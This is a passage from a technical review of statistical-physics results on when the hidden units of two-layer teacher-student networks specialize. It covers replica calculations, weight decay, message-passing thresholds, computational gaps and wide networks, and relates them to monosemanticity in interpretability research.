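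α_c = 2π[1/β + ε(0)] = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

This gives 6.85 examples per weight at β = 1, 1.83 at β = 5, 1.20 at β = 10 and 0.63 at β = 100, approaching 0.57 as β goes to infinity. At β = 100, the high-temperature estimate of 2π/β is ten times too low. At low noise, specialization in equilibrium begins with fewer examples than weights.

Close to the threshold, Δ grows as the square root of α − α_c. At β = 5, Δ² is about 0.43(α − α_c), so 11% more data than the threshold brings Δ to 0.3. The coefficient shrinks as β grows and vanishes in the limit of infinite β, where Δ grows linearly instead. In that limit δ = Δ solves both equations, and they reduce to

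α = 2πΔ · ε(Δ) / [(1 − Δ) · arcsin Δ].

The table gives solutions of the equations at β = 5 and in the limit, together with the three parts of a unit's squared length.

| β | α | Δ | Along the partner | Set by the sample alone | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 1.83 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 0.3 | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.40 | 0.5 | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| 5 | 3.16 | 0.7 | 49% | 3% | 48% |
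| 5 | 6.35 | 0.9 | 81% | under 1% | 19% |
| infinite | 0.74 | 0.3 | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| infinite | 0.85 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| infinite | 0.94 | 0.7 | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| infinite | above 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 5, overfitting accounts for very little of a unit's weights. With no noise it accounts for much more, and shortly after the onset of specialization, most of what copies trained on the same data share comes from the sample rather than the teacher. A researcher who retrained such a network on the same data and found the same units could not conclude that they represented features. Retraining on fresh data would be a better test, since the sample-specific part would change.

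In the limit of infinite β, specialization begins continuously, but Δ jumps from about 0.83 to 1 at α = 1, where a fully specialized solution becomes the best one. With error-function units, Δ jumps from 0 to 1 at that same point.

For large α, Afanah and Rosenow find a generalization error of 1/(2αβ), the same as for error-function units. An energy count explains why the result doesn't depend on the activation function. Near the teacher's weights, the training error is roughly quadratic, so training noise gives each of the NK weights an average energy of 1/(2β). Dividing the total energy by the number of examples gives 1/(2αβ). The remaining error therefore comes from training noise rather than incomplete specialization.

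Noise also largely determines how much data a strict standard of monosemanticity requires. The cutoff used by Jermyn and colleagues corresponds to Δ ≈ 0.999. Since 1 − Δ approaches 2/(αβ), reaching this cutoff takes about 400 examples per weight at β = 5, compared with just over one without noise. In equilibrium, the long gap between the first sign of specialization and nearly pure units is therefore mostly due to noise.

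### Weight decay and the memorization state

People who train networks usually let the length of the weight vectors vary and use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Barbier, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) studies this setup with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The probability of a set of weights then contains a Gaussian factor with variance 1/(βλ) per weight. When βλ = 1, this factor matches the distribution of the teacher's weights.

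The earlier paper *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, by Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, studied error-function units at high temperature, with the length of the student's weight vectors free to vary. Without weight decay, the vectors grew without limit. With weak decay, there was a first-order transition from very long vectors to vectors of about the teacher's length, separate from the specialization transition. It occurred even with a single hidden unit, which cannot specialize because there are no other units to differ from. A sudden drop in error is therefore not enough to show that units have specialized.

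Barbier and colleagues follow the symmetric, specialized and memorizing states. In their example, with squared activations at β = 10 and λ = 0.1, only the symmetric state exists up to α ≈ 0.7, and the other two appear beyond that. The example is a little awkward for studying monosemanticity because squared units can rotate without changing the output, so a student that has learned the teacher perfectly need not match it unit by unit.

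For ReLU units at β = 10 and λ = 0.1, the paper finds a continuous transition from the symmetric to the specialized state. In the limit of infinite β with λ = 0.01, it finds a jump from the memorization state to the specialized state. For error-function units, the transition is a jump in both cases.

The simulations used 500 inputs and 10 hidden units, and most ran noisy gradient descent (Langevin dynamics). Some runs started from random weights and others near the teacher's weights. Each plotted point averages 500 sets of weights sampled after the run had settled. At β = 10, the overlaps and errors agree well with the theory, even though the theory assumes a large number of hidden units. With error-function units, runs that started near the teacher's weights followed the specialized state from the point where it first exists in the theory. Runs that started from random weights reached that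 state only beyond the predicted transition.

At β = 10,000, which approximates infinite β, randomly started runs followed the memorization state at small α. So did ordinary gradient descent, although it is not guaranteed to find the lowest training loss. Gradient descent reached the specialized state only at α ≈ 2.3 for ReLU units and 2.5 for error-function units, or about 11,500 and 12,500 examples for this network of 5,000 weights. The best possible learner needs only 5,000 examples to reproduce the noiseless teacher perfectly. Each run used a single data set, so the exact figures may change with another sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a more than twofold difference.

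Between one and two examples per weight, gradient descent fails to find the teacher's units even though the data are sufficient to identify them. The student's units become distinct from one another but don't match the teacher's. More data eventually solves the problem. This is perhaps the most useful result here for anyone interested in real networks.

The paper also maps the states of error-function students by α and weight decay λ, for noiseless labels and infinite β. Below α = 1, students cannot specialize and are in either the symmetric or the memorization state. Strong weight decay keeps them symmetric, which gives a lower error on new inputs. Above α = 1, students can specialize, but only if the decay is much weaker, because strong decay prevents their units from aligning with the teacher. The best λ therefore drops abruptly as the data increase. It lies close to the boundary where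 memorization stops being the most favorable state. Memorization can remain metastable beyond that boundary, and training can still get stuck in it. The map does not cover ReLU units.

### Why the two ReLU results differ

The papers seem to conflict largely because "infinite β" means different things in them. With fixed-length vectors, every set of weights of the right length that fits the examples perfectly is equally likely. When α is below 1, there are a great many such sets, and the typical one determines the overlaps. With a fixed amount of weight decay, infinite β instead selects the weights that minimize the training error plus the penalty. Apart from swaps of hidden units, that is normally a single set of weights, even if it is untypical. The copies then all coincide, and each unit's weights are fully determined. With little data, this solution memorizes the examples, and its units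 differ from one another but do not align with anything in the teacher.

The fixed-length student at infinite β is also Bayes-optimal, meaning that its assumptions (vectors of the correct length and labels without noise) match how the teacher and its labels were generated. The teacher is then statistically equivalent to another copy of the student, so the student must overlap with the teacher as much as it does with a copy. This is why δ = Δ in that limit, and it rules out a memorization state in equilibrium. Barbier and colleagues likewise report that memorization disappears in the Bayes-optimal case.

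Afanah and Rosenow compare only the symmetric and specialized states, which might look like the source of the disagreement. But their equations also contain the memorization state. Setting Δ = 0 in the second equation and letting δ become small gives the point where it first appears:

α = α_c · [1 + 1/(β · ε(0))].

The memorization state always appears after specialization has begun, although the gap narrows as β grows. It appears at 5.85 for β = 5, 2.52 for β = 10 and 0.70 for β = 100, while specialization begins at 1.83, 1.20 and 0.63. Within this fixed-length theory, including the memorization state would not make the onset of specialization discontinuous.

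The assumption of replica symmetry is less secure. In the limit of infinite β, the same equations imply that students with Δ = 0 can fit the examples perfectly up to α ≈ 1.38. This can't be right, since above α = 1 there are more equations than weights, and almost no weights other than the teacher's should satisfy them all. The memorization state probably breaks replica symmetry, as Ahr and colleagues suspected for its sigmoidal counterpart. Barbier and colleagues also suggest that replica symmetry breaking may be why their randomly started runs fail to reach equilibrium. The simulations support the existence of the memorization state, but its exact boundaries are less certain.

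A map of the ReLU states in which β and λ vary separately would settle most of this. If the explanation above is correct, the onset should stay continuous at any β if βλ is held at 1, but become a jump as β grows at fixed λ. One could also repeat the ReLU simulations at β = 10,000 while resetting every weight vector to the teacher's length after each step. Runs started from random weights and runs started near the teacher should then agree around the onset, provided the former have time to settle. If they end in different states, either the fixed-length theory is missing a state or the dynamics are too slow to test it.

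The calculation with weight decay is more relevant to trained networks, since training doesn't normally sample evenly from all the weights that fit the data.

### What a unit looks like before it specializes

In the symmetric state of a wide network with fixed-length weight vectors, only a small part of each student unit is a blend of the teacher's features. In Afanah and Rosenow's solution, each student unit has an overlap of S = 1/K with every teacher unit, so its squared overlaps add up to K · (1/K²) = 1/K. With K = 100 hidden units, only 1% of a unit's squared length lies in the space of teacher features, and each feature accounts for a hundredth of that 1%. The other 99% lies in directions that have no effect on the teacher's output.

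Yet the student as a whole has learned the sum of the teacher vectors. Each student vector is 1/K times that sum plus a large remainder, and the remainders cancel exactly when the student vectors are added. The examples place almost no other constraint on the remainders, so the data have in effect determined only N combinations of the NK weights, one for each input. Two copies trained on the same examples confirm this. Any unit in one copy has an overlap of only 1/K with any unit in the other, and the shared teacher sum accounts for all of it.

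The student's match with the teacher is easy to miss when looking at single units. In a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, a unit's predicted overlap with each feature is 0.01. This is about the typical overlap between two random vectors with 10,000 components, so a symmetric unit looks much like a random one. The match becomes obvious only when one adds up the student units.

This also distinguishes the symmetric state from polysemantic neurons as they are usually discussed. If units are a rotated version of the features, undoing the rotation recovers the features, and features in superposition may be separable when they are sparse. A symmetric committee contains only one direction from the teacher's feature space, the sum of all the features, so the inputs to its hidden units could predict just 1/K of the variance of any single feature. No method of untangling the units would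 recover the individual features, because the student has not learned them yet.

Weight decay increases the share of each unit's squared length that lies in the teacher's feature space. When the number of examples is proportional to N, Barbier and colleagues find that the free part of each weight keeps the variance 1/(βλ) that it would have without data. At βλ = 1, a unit looks as it does with fixed-length vectors. At βλ = 10 and with 100 hidden units, the free part has a squared length of 0.1 and the teacher part is still 0.01, so about 9% of the total lies in the teacher's feature space. Stronger decay shrinks the free part further and brings the units closer to an even mixture of all the features. The individual features still can't be recovered, because every unit contains the same mixture.

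## Proved thresholds and the limits of efficient algorithms

Replica calculations involve steps that nobody has justified in general, and they describe where a student would end up given unlimited time. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) addresses both problems by proving the replica formula for a class of two-layer networks, under one assumption, and presenting a fast algorithm whose performance can be predicted from theory. With many hidden units, this algorithm stays in the symmetric state even when it has far more examples than specialization requires.

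### What the theorem covers

The student in the theorem is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has all the information about the teacher except the weights. It counts each possible set of weights in proportion to its probability given the examples. No learner can estimate the weights more accurately on average, so if this student cannot distinguish the teacher's units, no other learner can.

The overlaps between the K student units and the K teacher units form a K × K matrix q, and Δ is the difference between its diagonal and off-diagonal entries. As N grows with K and P/N fixed, the theorem gives the free energy as the optimum of an explicit function of q and a second K × K matrix, r. This reduces a problem with NK unknown weights to one with two small matrices. For Gaussian weights, the optimum satisfies

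r = (P/N) · E[h hᵀ], q = r(I + r)⁻¹.

Here h is a list of K numbers. Each is the correction that a single label implies for the student's current estimate of one hidden unit's input. The matrix r adds up this evidence over all the examples, and the second equation converts it into overlaps. With a single unit, r = 1 gives an overlap of 0.5 and r = 9 gives 0.9. Because h depends on q, the equations can have several solutions, and the theorem specifies which one describes the ideal student.

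The proof gradually replaces the real problem with two much easier ones, each involving only K unknown numbers, and tracks how the free energy changes. One step requires the overlaps to be nearly the same for all typical weights and data sets. Aubin and colleagues could show this only by assuming an inequality about how certain averages respond to small changes in the problem. This uniformity amounts to replica symmetry, so replica symmetry holds for the Bayes-optimal student if the inequality does. The argument does not extend to a student with the wrong weight decay, such as one in the memorization state.

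The ideal student gives equal weight to every ordering of its hidden units, so its average estimate would be the same for every unit, however much data it had. The precise statement about overlaps therefore requires a hint about the teacher's weights that favors one ordering, though the hint can be vanishingly small.

### Approximate message passing

The algorithm is a version of approximate message passing, or AMP. It keeps an estimate of every weight, along with a measure of its uncertainty, and repeats four steps:

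1. For each example, use the current weights to estimate the inputs to the K hidden units.
2. Compare these estimates with the label and calculate the corrections h.
3. For each input position, collect the corrections from all the examples, each multiplied by that example's input.
4. Combine the result with the known distribution of the teacher's weights to get new estimates and uncertainties.

The first and third steps also subtract a term for the effect of the previous round's estimates. Otherwise, an estimate would feed back through the corrections and count as new evidence. Subtracting the term makes the errors in each round behave like fresh Gaussian noise, so the overlaps after one round determine the overlaps after the next. This rule, called state evolution, consists of applying the two equations above repeatedly. Mathematicians have proved it for any fixed number of rounds as N goes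 to infinity, and AMP agreed closely with it in simulations with 10,000 inputs and two hidden units.

AMP therefore stops at a solution of the same equations that describe the ideal student. The ideal student is at the best solution, but AMP starts from overlaps near zero and stops at the first stable solution it reaches, which may be a different one. If there is only one stable solution, no learner can do better than AMP.

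*Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) relies on earlier proofs that AMP is optimal among first-order methods, a large class that includes gradient descent. Many researchers also believe that no efficient algorithm can beat AMP on problems like these, but this is a conjecture with known exceptions. The paper mentions parity functions, which AMP cannot learn from a number of examples proportional to N, although Gaussian elimination learns them efficiently when the labels have no noise.

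### Two hidden units and many

Aubin and colleagues worked out the thresholds for sign units, with the sign of their sum as the label.

| Teacher | Event | P/N | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, Gaussian weights | AMP and the ideal student specialize | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 2 units, weights of ±1 | Ideal student recovers the teacher exactly | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 2 units, weights of ±1 | AMP specializes | 1.58 | 0.79 |
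| 2 units, weights of ±1 | AMP recovers the teacher exactly | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Many units, Gaussian weights | Specialized state first appears | 7.17K | 7.17 |
| Many units, Gaussian weights | Specialized state becomes optimal | 7.65K | 7.65 |

With two units and Gaussian weights, the specialization transition is continuous and approximate message passing (AMP) matches the ideal student. With fewer than about one example per weight, no learner can tell that the labels come from two different weight vectors.

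Weights of ±1 can be recovered exactly from a finite number of examples per input dimension, because each weight carries only one bit. A network with two units has two such weights, or two bits, per input dimension. If ties count as zero, a label takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so it carries at most 1.5 bits. Exact recovery therefore needs at least 1.33 examples per input dimension. The ideal student achieves it with 1.54, while AMP needs 1.99, about 29% more. Between 1.54 and 1.99, the examples determine the weights but no known efficient algorithm finds them, which is called a statistical-to-computational gap.

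The gap is much larger with many units. The results for this case are less secure than the theorem because they assume that all units follow the same pattern and use a non-rigorous large-K expansion. According to the paper's equations, the specialized state becomes optimal at 7.65 examples per weight, where Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.93. A student drawn at random from those that fit the data would then have 87% of each unit's squared weight length along one teacher feature. Its chance of mislabeling a new input would drop from 0.28 to 0.20 and keep falling with more data, approximately as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight.

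AMP does not make this jump. At large K, one round of state evolution turns a small Δ into about 0.36αΔ², where α is the number of examples per weight. The Δ is squared because the sign function, like the error function, has no quadratic part. With α = 10, a Δ of 0.1 shrinks to 0.036 and then to 0.005. AMP reaches the specialized state only if Δ starts above roughly 0.4, and a random start with 10,000 inputs gives a Δ of around 0.01.

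Aubin and colleagues conclude that the symmetric state is stable while P/N is far below K², or equivalently while α is far below K. With 100 hidden units, the ideal student specializes at 7.65 examples per weight, while AMP needs on the order of 100. They did not calculate the constant, which could change the AMP figure considerably. The high-temperature stability limit for error-function units grows with K in the same way.

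While AMP is stuck, it estimates every hidden unit as the average of all the teacher's vectors. The random remainders that make up most of a symmetric student's weights cancel in this estimate, leaving an even mixture of the features. These units are perfectly polysemantic by any measure based on weights, and above 7.65 examples per weight this is no longer due to a lack of data.

### Which activation functions have a large gap

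Recent work attributes the size of the gap to the activation function g. For directions that AMP does not pick up immediately, proofs about AMP had assumed a small hint about the teacher, and Troiani and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that a random start works as well. *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) supported AMP's threshold by another route, using spectral methods derived by linearizing AMP that achieve the optimal threshold for detecting the teacher's directions. *The Generative Leap* (2025) studies how the number of examples must grow with N. It extends an exponent that earlier work had established for single directions and for two other classes of algorithm, statistical queries and low-degree polynomials.

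How the requirement grows with K is more informative for committee machines with many units. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) defines an exponent n as the smallest whole number for which the average of g(z)ⁿ(z² − 1) is not zero, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The exponent is 1 if g has a quadratic part, as ReLU and GELU do, and 2 if g is the error function.

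The exponent matters because, when a student learns one teacher unit, the other K − 1 act as noise, and that unit contributes only 1/K of the output variance. With a signal this weak, the ideal student needs a P/N of order K, while AMP needs one of order Kⁿ. The number of examples needed per weight therefore stays constant for the ideal student as the network gets wider, but grows as Kⁿ⁻¹ for AMP.

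Defilippis and colleagues proved the result for AMP when g is an even function. For other activation functions they have a statistical-physics calculation, which gives these results:

- The ideal student specializes by about one example per weight, whatever the exponent. This agrees with the earlier replica result for error-function units without noise.
- If n = 1, AMP specializes at a fixed number of examples per weight.
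- If n is larger, AMP stays symmetric at least as long as P/N grows more slowly than K to the power 1.5. The paper considers this bound too low and leaves open whether Kⁿ is correct.

Kⁿ may not always be right. For sign units, any power of the activation is either the sign function or 1, so the average is always zero and n is infinite. Yet the high-temperature expansion, which gives 4πK for the error function, gives a finite value of πK/2 for sign units with a summed output. Their cubic part makes the symmetric state unstable, but n does not reflect this. For functions that are not even, the true requirement may therefore depend on more than n.

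When K is much smaller than N, the quadratic part of ReLU that makes the transition continuous also prevents the gap from growing with K. A wide ReLU committee should therefore be much easier to specialize than a wide sigmoidal one. In ReLU networks whose width is proportional to N, sampling has reached the specialized state only when started close to the teacher.

### Why linear units never specialize

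Aubin and colleagues also show that a committee with linear hidden units has no specialization transition, even if a nonlinear function acts on the sum of their outputs. The committee's output depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so rotating the units among themselves in any way that preserves this sum leaves every label unchanged. The examples therefore contain no information about how the sum divides into units. The equations for q make all its entries equal, and Δ stays at zero even with unlimited data.

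Some nonlinear units, such as squared units, keep this freedom. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) finds that, with Gaussian weights, wide networks specialize only if the activation function has components of degree higher than two. If the teacher's weights are ±1, most rotations would produce impossible weights, so the student can use its prior knowledge of the weights to identify the units even where the labels alone do not.

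Defilippis and colleagues count a student as specialized once it has learned any direction in the space of teacher features other than their sum. They note that this is weaker than matching student units to teacher units one by one. For example, four orthogonal student units that each mix four features equally would qualify. Squared units have n = 1 and meet this definition easily, although nothing in the labels would make them monosemantic. A quadratic part in the activation function helps the student detect that there are several features, but the higher-degree parts are needed to align each unit with one of them.

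### What gradient descent can reach

Since AMP is optimal among first-order methods, its threshold is also a lower limit for gradient descent, at least for runs whose number of steps does not grow with N. Gradient descent may do worse, because AMP uses the teacher's activation function, weight distribution and noise level, which are unavailable in ordinary training.

For a committee of sign units with a summed output, Troiani and colleagues show that AMP picks up the sum of the teacher's vectors in a single round, for any number of examples proportional to N. Only the differences between units have a threshold. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) finds the same division for gradient descent. If the labels depend symmetrically on two teacher units, the sum of the two vectors is typically an easy direction and their difference a hard one. After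 any fixed number of steps, the student's weights are still almost at right angles to the hard direction.

By then the gradient is small, and further progress depends on the curvature of the training error. The student can leave this region if the error curves downwards along some direction that correlates with the hard one. Montanari and Wang proved how much data it takes for such a direction to appear. A heuristic argument and simulations suggest, but do not prove, that gradient descent then follows it.

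The main example is a single GELU unit that learns the square of one projection of the input. The best algorithms need 0.5 examples per input dimension, while the predicted threshold for gradient descent is about 6.0, or 12 times as many. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 input dimensions agree well with the prediction. Starting from a good spectral estimate instead of random weights reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold. Gradient descent needs more examples than the best algorithms because the curvature weights the examples in a way that depends on the loss and the activation function, and this weighting is not the best one for finding the hidden direction. The factor of 12 does not carry over to committees, however, because a single unit cannot specialize.

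For ReLU committees, the noise sensitivity exponent rules out a gap that grows with K, but it allows a constant-factor gap, such as the delay of more than twofold that Barbier and colleagues saw in simulations. Running AMP on the same data sets would show how much of that delay is due to gradient descent itself.

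## Wide hidden layers and the order in which features are learned

Most of the thresholds so far are for students with far fewer hidden units than inputs. Layers in real networks are often about as wide as their inputs, and a student that wide can learn much more before its units specialize.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) works out the best possible performance when the number of hidden units K grows in proportion to the input dimension N. The number of weights, NK, and the number of examples are then both proportional to N². The paper improves on an approximation in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to several hidden layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning*.

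Teacher unit m has an output weight vₘ, so the teacher's output is (1/√K) · Σₘ vₘ g(yₘ). The output weights are all 1 in a committee machine, but here they can differ, with a mean square of 1. A feature with a larger output weight has more effect on the labels. The teacher's other weights are random, and the labels contain Gaussian noise. The student is Bayes-optimal and knows the output weights. Knowing them doesn't improve its best performance in a large network, because there are only K output weights, compared with NK other weights.

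The papers report examples per squared input dimension. This section uses examples per weight, which is twice their figure in most of their simulations because those have half as many hidden units as inputs. Errors are again averages of ½(σ − τ)² for a typical student, excluding label noise. For a Bayes-optimal student, this equals the squared error of the average prediction of many such students.

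### What a wide student learns first

The Hermite expansion splits the teacher's output into parts of degree one, two, three and so on. Each part depends on a different combination of the teacher's weights:

- The linear part depends on the sum Σₘ vₘbₘ, which has N entries.
- The quadratic part depends on the matrix Σₘ vₘbₘbₘᵀ, which has about N²/2 distinct entries.
- The cubic part depends on a three-way array with about N³/6 distinct entries.

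With 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, these combinations have 150, 11,325 and 573,800 entries. Two examples per weight makes 22,500 examples. That is far more than the linear part requires and enough for a fair estimate of the quadratic part, but the cubic part has 25 unknowns for every example. The student can learn the cubic part only indirectly, by finding the 11,250 weights that generate it and every higher part. Until then, the parts of degree three and above behave like extra noise in the labels.

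In a wide network, an unspecialized student unit has an overlap of order 1/√N with each teacher unit. The squares of K such overlaps add up to about K/N, which stays finite as the network grows, while their cubes add up to at most K/N^1.5, which vanishes. Many weak overlaps can therefore carry the quadratic part, but the higher-order parts require a strong overlap with one teacher unit. In a narrow committee, weak overlaps can carry only the linear part.

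Barbier and colleagues call this first stage the universal phase, because the student's error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. The student learns the best approximation to the teacher that a network of quadratic units can provide. At most a vanishing fraction of its units align with any teacher unit.

For ReLU units this approximation is very good. The quadratic part of a ReLU has a variance of 0.080, and all higher-order parts together have 0.011. A student that has learned only the linear part has an error of 0.091. The narrow ReLU committee plateaus at this error and can reduce it further only by specializing, but a wide student can remove nearly nine tenths of it without specializing. With 10 examples per weight and almost noiseless labels, the paper gives an error of 0.0122 for the unspecialized solution, close to its floor of 0.0113. The averaged prediction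 then accounts for over 96% of the variance in the teacher's output, although no unit represents a single feature. The specialized solution has an error of about 0.00001 at the same point, so specialization still reduces the error greatly in relative terms.

An odd activation function has no quadratic part to learn. For tanh(2x), the error stays at about 0.10 throughout the universal phase and drops suddenly when units specialize.

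The unspecialized units of a wide ReLU network are mixed differently from those of a narrow committee. A narrow symmetric student has learned only the sum of the features, whereas the matrix Σₘ vₘbₘbₘᵀ contains information about the whole space they span. But if the output weights are equal, rotating the teacher's units among themselves leaves the matrix unchanged, so it does not show how that space divides into features. This resembles the rotated units that have full capacity for every feature but correspond to no single one. In a network with 150 inputs and 75 features, chance alone gives a unit an overlap of about 0.2 with its best feature, or roughly 5% of its squared length, so an overlap of that size is no evidence of specialization.

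### Stronger features get their own units first

A teacher unit's contribution to the variance of the output is proportional to vₘ². Let Q(v) be the overlap between a student unit with output weight v and its partner. For odd activation functions and Gaussian weights, the equations of Barbier and colleagues reduce to one condition:

Q(v) / (1 − Q(v)) = α · v² · G′(Q(v)) / (s² + ε_g).

Here α is the number of examples per weight, s² is the variance of the label noise, and G(Q) = a₃Q³ + a₅Q⁵ + …, where aₙ is again the mean square of the degree-n part of the activation function. The error ε_g is the average of v² · [G(1) − G(Q(v))] over all units.

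The right-hand side measures how much information the examples contain about one unit's weights. It increases with the amount of data and with v², and decreases with the noise, which includes everything the student cannot yet predict. For small Q, G′(Q) is proportional to Q², so a slight alignment cannot persist and a unit's alignment has to jump, as it does for error-function units in a narrow committee.

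In one example from the papers, the teacher's output weights are 3/√5, 1/√5, −1/√5 and −3/√5, each shared by a quarter of its units. The squared weights are 1.8 and 0.2, so the strong half of the units supplies 90% of the output's variance. The activation function is tanh(2x) and the noise variance is 0.1. The values below come from solving the condition and comparing free energies to find where each jump occurs.

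| Output weights | Units that specialize | Examples per weight | Their overlap after the jump | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 | Strong half | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.103, 0.062 |
| ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 | Weak half | 11 | 0.76 | 0.016, 0.012 |
| All equal to 1 | All | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.103, 0.056 |

Barbier and colleagues see the second jump at about 10 examples per weight and likewise find that it changes the error little. The weak features have a ninth of the strong features' signal but need only five or six times as much data, because by then the strong features have largely stopped acting as noise.

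Just before the second jump, the strong units have overlaps of nearly 0.99 with their partners, while the weak units have no partners. This mixture, which the high-temperature equations could not describe, is the best state for that amount of data.

When all the output weights are equal, nothing distinguishes the units from each other, and almost all of them specialize at a single transition. If the output weights instead follow a continuous distribution, there is a continuous sequence of transitions. With Gaussian output weights, the units whose weights are close to zero remain unaligned even with plenty of data.

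The first transition also takes fewer examples when the output weights are unequal. For ReLU units with almost noiseless labels, Barbier and colleagues put it at 0.44 examples per weight when all output weights are 1, 0.24 when they are randomly +1 or −1, and 0.04 when they are Gaussian. At 0.04, only the strongest features begin to get their own units.

In this model, the features that account for a large share of the output's variance get their own units first. A similar pattern appears in the attention heads of language models. Studying features that matter a great deal but only on rare inputs would require a different model, because every feature in this one is active on every input.

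### Why purely quadratic units never specialize

If the activation function is x², the labels depend on the teacher's weights only through the matrix Σₘ vₘbₘbₘᵀ, so the student can never rule out a rotation of units that share an output weight from the labels alone. If half the output weights are +1 and half are −1, each half can rotate separately. Knowing that the teacher's weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution does not help, because that distribution has no preferred direction.

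Swapping hidden units also leaves the labels unchanged, but it does not prevent specialization, because there are far fewer possible orderings than rotations. With 75 units and equal output weights, a rotation has 75 · 74/2 = 2,775 free angles, about a quarter as many as there are weights. The rotations therefore account for a sizable share of the student's total uncertainty, and a vanishingly small hint cannot determine the rotation. Such a hint is enough to fix the order of the units, since swaps contribute a negligible share of the uncertainty.

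With noiseless labels and enough data, a quadratic student can therefore predict perfectly although its units still do not match the teacher's.

### How far to trust the formulas

Barbier and colleagues "do not expect these formulas to be exact". They assume that the outputs of several students and the teacher on the same random input are jointly Gaussian. They also replace the intractable true distribution of the matrix Σₘ vₘbₘbₘᵀ with a simpler one that has the same average similarity between copies of the student.

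When the formulas are applied directly to quadratic units with Gaussian weights, they predict some specialization even with fewer hidden units than inputs, which contradicts a rigorous result. The free energies of the right and wrong solutions differ by no more than about 1%, so numerical error could be responsible. The approximation in the first paper avoids this mistake. It puts the ReLU transition at about 11 examples per weight for equal output weights and a noise variance of 0.1, but the later work found that it places such transitions systematically too high.

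The troublesome matrix drops out when there is no quadratic part. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the formulas are then exact for a single hidden layer, including the tanh example, and they have a partial proof for a special case. The thresholds for tanh units are therefore better supported than those for ReLU units.

The same paper also tested the theory on less artificial inputs, MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels and labeled by a random tanh teacher. A version of the theory that uses only the correlations between pixels predicted the error well, except when there was little data. This is some evidence that the results do not require independent inputs. But the teacher's features were still random directions, so the test does not cover sparse features or features that people would recognize in the images.

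### Which algorithms find the specialized state

For the main tests, Barbier and colleagues used 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and a noise variance of 0.1, and averaged each point over 10 teachers and training sets. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), ADAM and a form of message passing. HMC draws student weights from the theoretical distribution by following its gradient with momentum, starting either at the teacher's weights or at random ones. ADAM is a standard optimizer for training neural networks. The message-passing method estimates the quadratic matrix and treats all higher parts as noise, so by design it cannot find the specialized state. With equal output weights and enough data for specialization, the methods ended up as follows.

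| Method | ReLU | tanh(2x) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC from the teacher's weights | Specialized | Specialized |
| HMC from random weights | Universal | Specialized |
| ADAM | Close to universal | Well above the specialized error |
| Message passing | Universal | Universal |

The runs that start at the teacher's weights confirm that the specialized state exists and has the predicted error. They don't show whether a student could find that state without starting there. With ±1 weights and equal or random-sign output weights, a different Monte Carlo method found the specialized state only when it started near the teacher.

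HMC's success with tanh units probably depends on the network being small. In longer runs at several sizes, Barbier and colleagues found that both HMC and ADAM quickly approach the universal solution and then stall. For both activation functions, HMC stalls at the error predicted for that solution. The student begins to specialize only after this plateau, which lasts longer in larger networks.

To measure the delay, Barbier and colleagues counted the updates ADAM took to outperform the universal solution. They used ReLU units with almost no noise and 10 examples per weight, which is over 20 times the amount of data at which specialization becomes optimal. For equal output weights, training time fits an exponential function of N much better than a power of N. At the strictest error target, χ², which measures misfit, is 5.6 for the exponential and 32 for the power law. HMC gave a similar result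 with a polynomial activation function. For Gaussian output weights, neither curve fits clearly better, so those networks may be easier to train.

The condition for Q(v) may explain the exponential times. With equal output weights, a tanh(2x) activation and five examples per weight, a unit's overlap with a teacher unit must reach about 0.29 before training on the data increases it further. A network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units has 5,625 student-teacher pairs, and at a random start about one of them exceeds 0.29 by chance. With 1,000 inputs and 500 units, the probability that any pair exceeds it is less than one in a trillion. This estimate ignores how the weights move during training, but it would explain why a random start can succeed in a small network and fail in a larger one.

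Making the student wider than the teacher lowers the error but doesn't make the student specialize. In one experiment with ReLU units, the teacher had 100 hidden units and the student had up to 500. A student with 100 units, trained with ADAM, reached about twice the squared error of the universal solution's averaged prediction. With 500 units, the error fell to roughly the level expected from averaging five independent unspecialized students, which is still well above the error of the specialized solution. The extra units seem to have helped by averaging out errors.

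Barbier and colleagues conjecture that, at least for targets like these, no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of N can do better than the averaged universal prediction. If they are right, the units of a wide network with equally important features can stay mixed long after there are enough examples to separate them. In narrow networks at very low noise, gradient descent specialized once it had a few times more data. In the wide networks, ADAM was still slow with more than 20 times the threshold amount, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the delay.

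### Deeper networks specialize from the input side

With two hidden layers, the layer next to the input specializes first. Barbier and colleagues studied this case for activation functions without a quadratic part, using tanh networks with 200 inputs and 100 units in each hidden layer. According to their equations, the second layer's units cannot align with the teacher's until some first-layer units have. But the student can learn part of the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix separately, much as a student with one hidden layer can learn the quadratic matrix.

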